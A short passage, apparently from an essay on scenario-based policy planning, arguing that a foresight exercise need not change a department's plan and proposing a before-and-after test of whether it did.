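Using a framework also doesn't always change a decision. A department can spend a day discussing five futures and then carry on with its existing plan, which may be the right result if the plan works in all five. To test whether the exercise made a difference, officials could write down their preferred policy and the conditions under which they would abandon it, both before and after the discussion. If neither the policy nor the conditions had changed, the extra dimensions would have given them no new reason to act.
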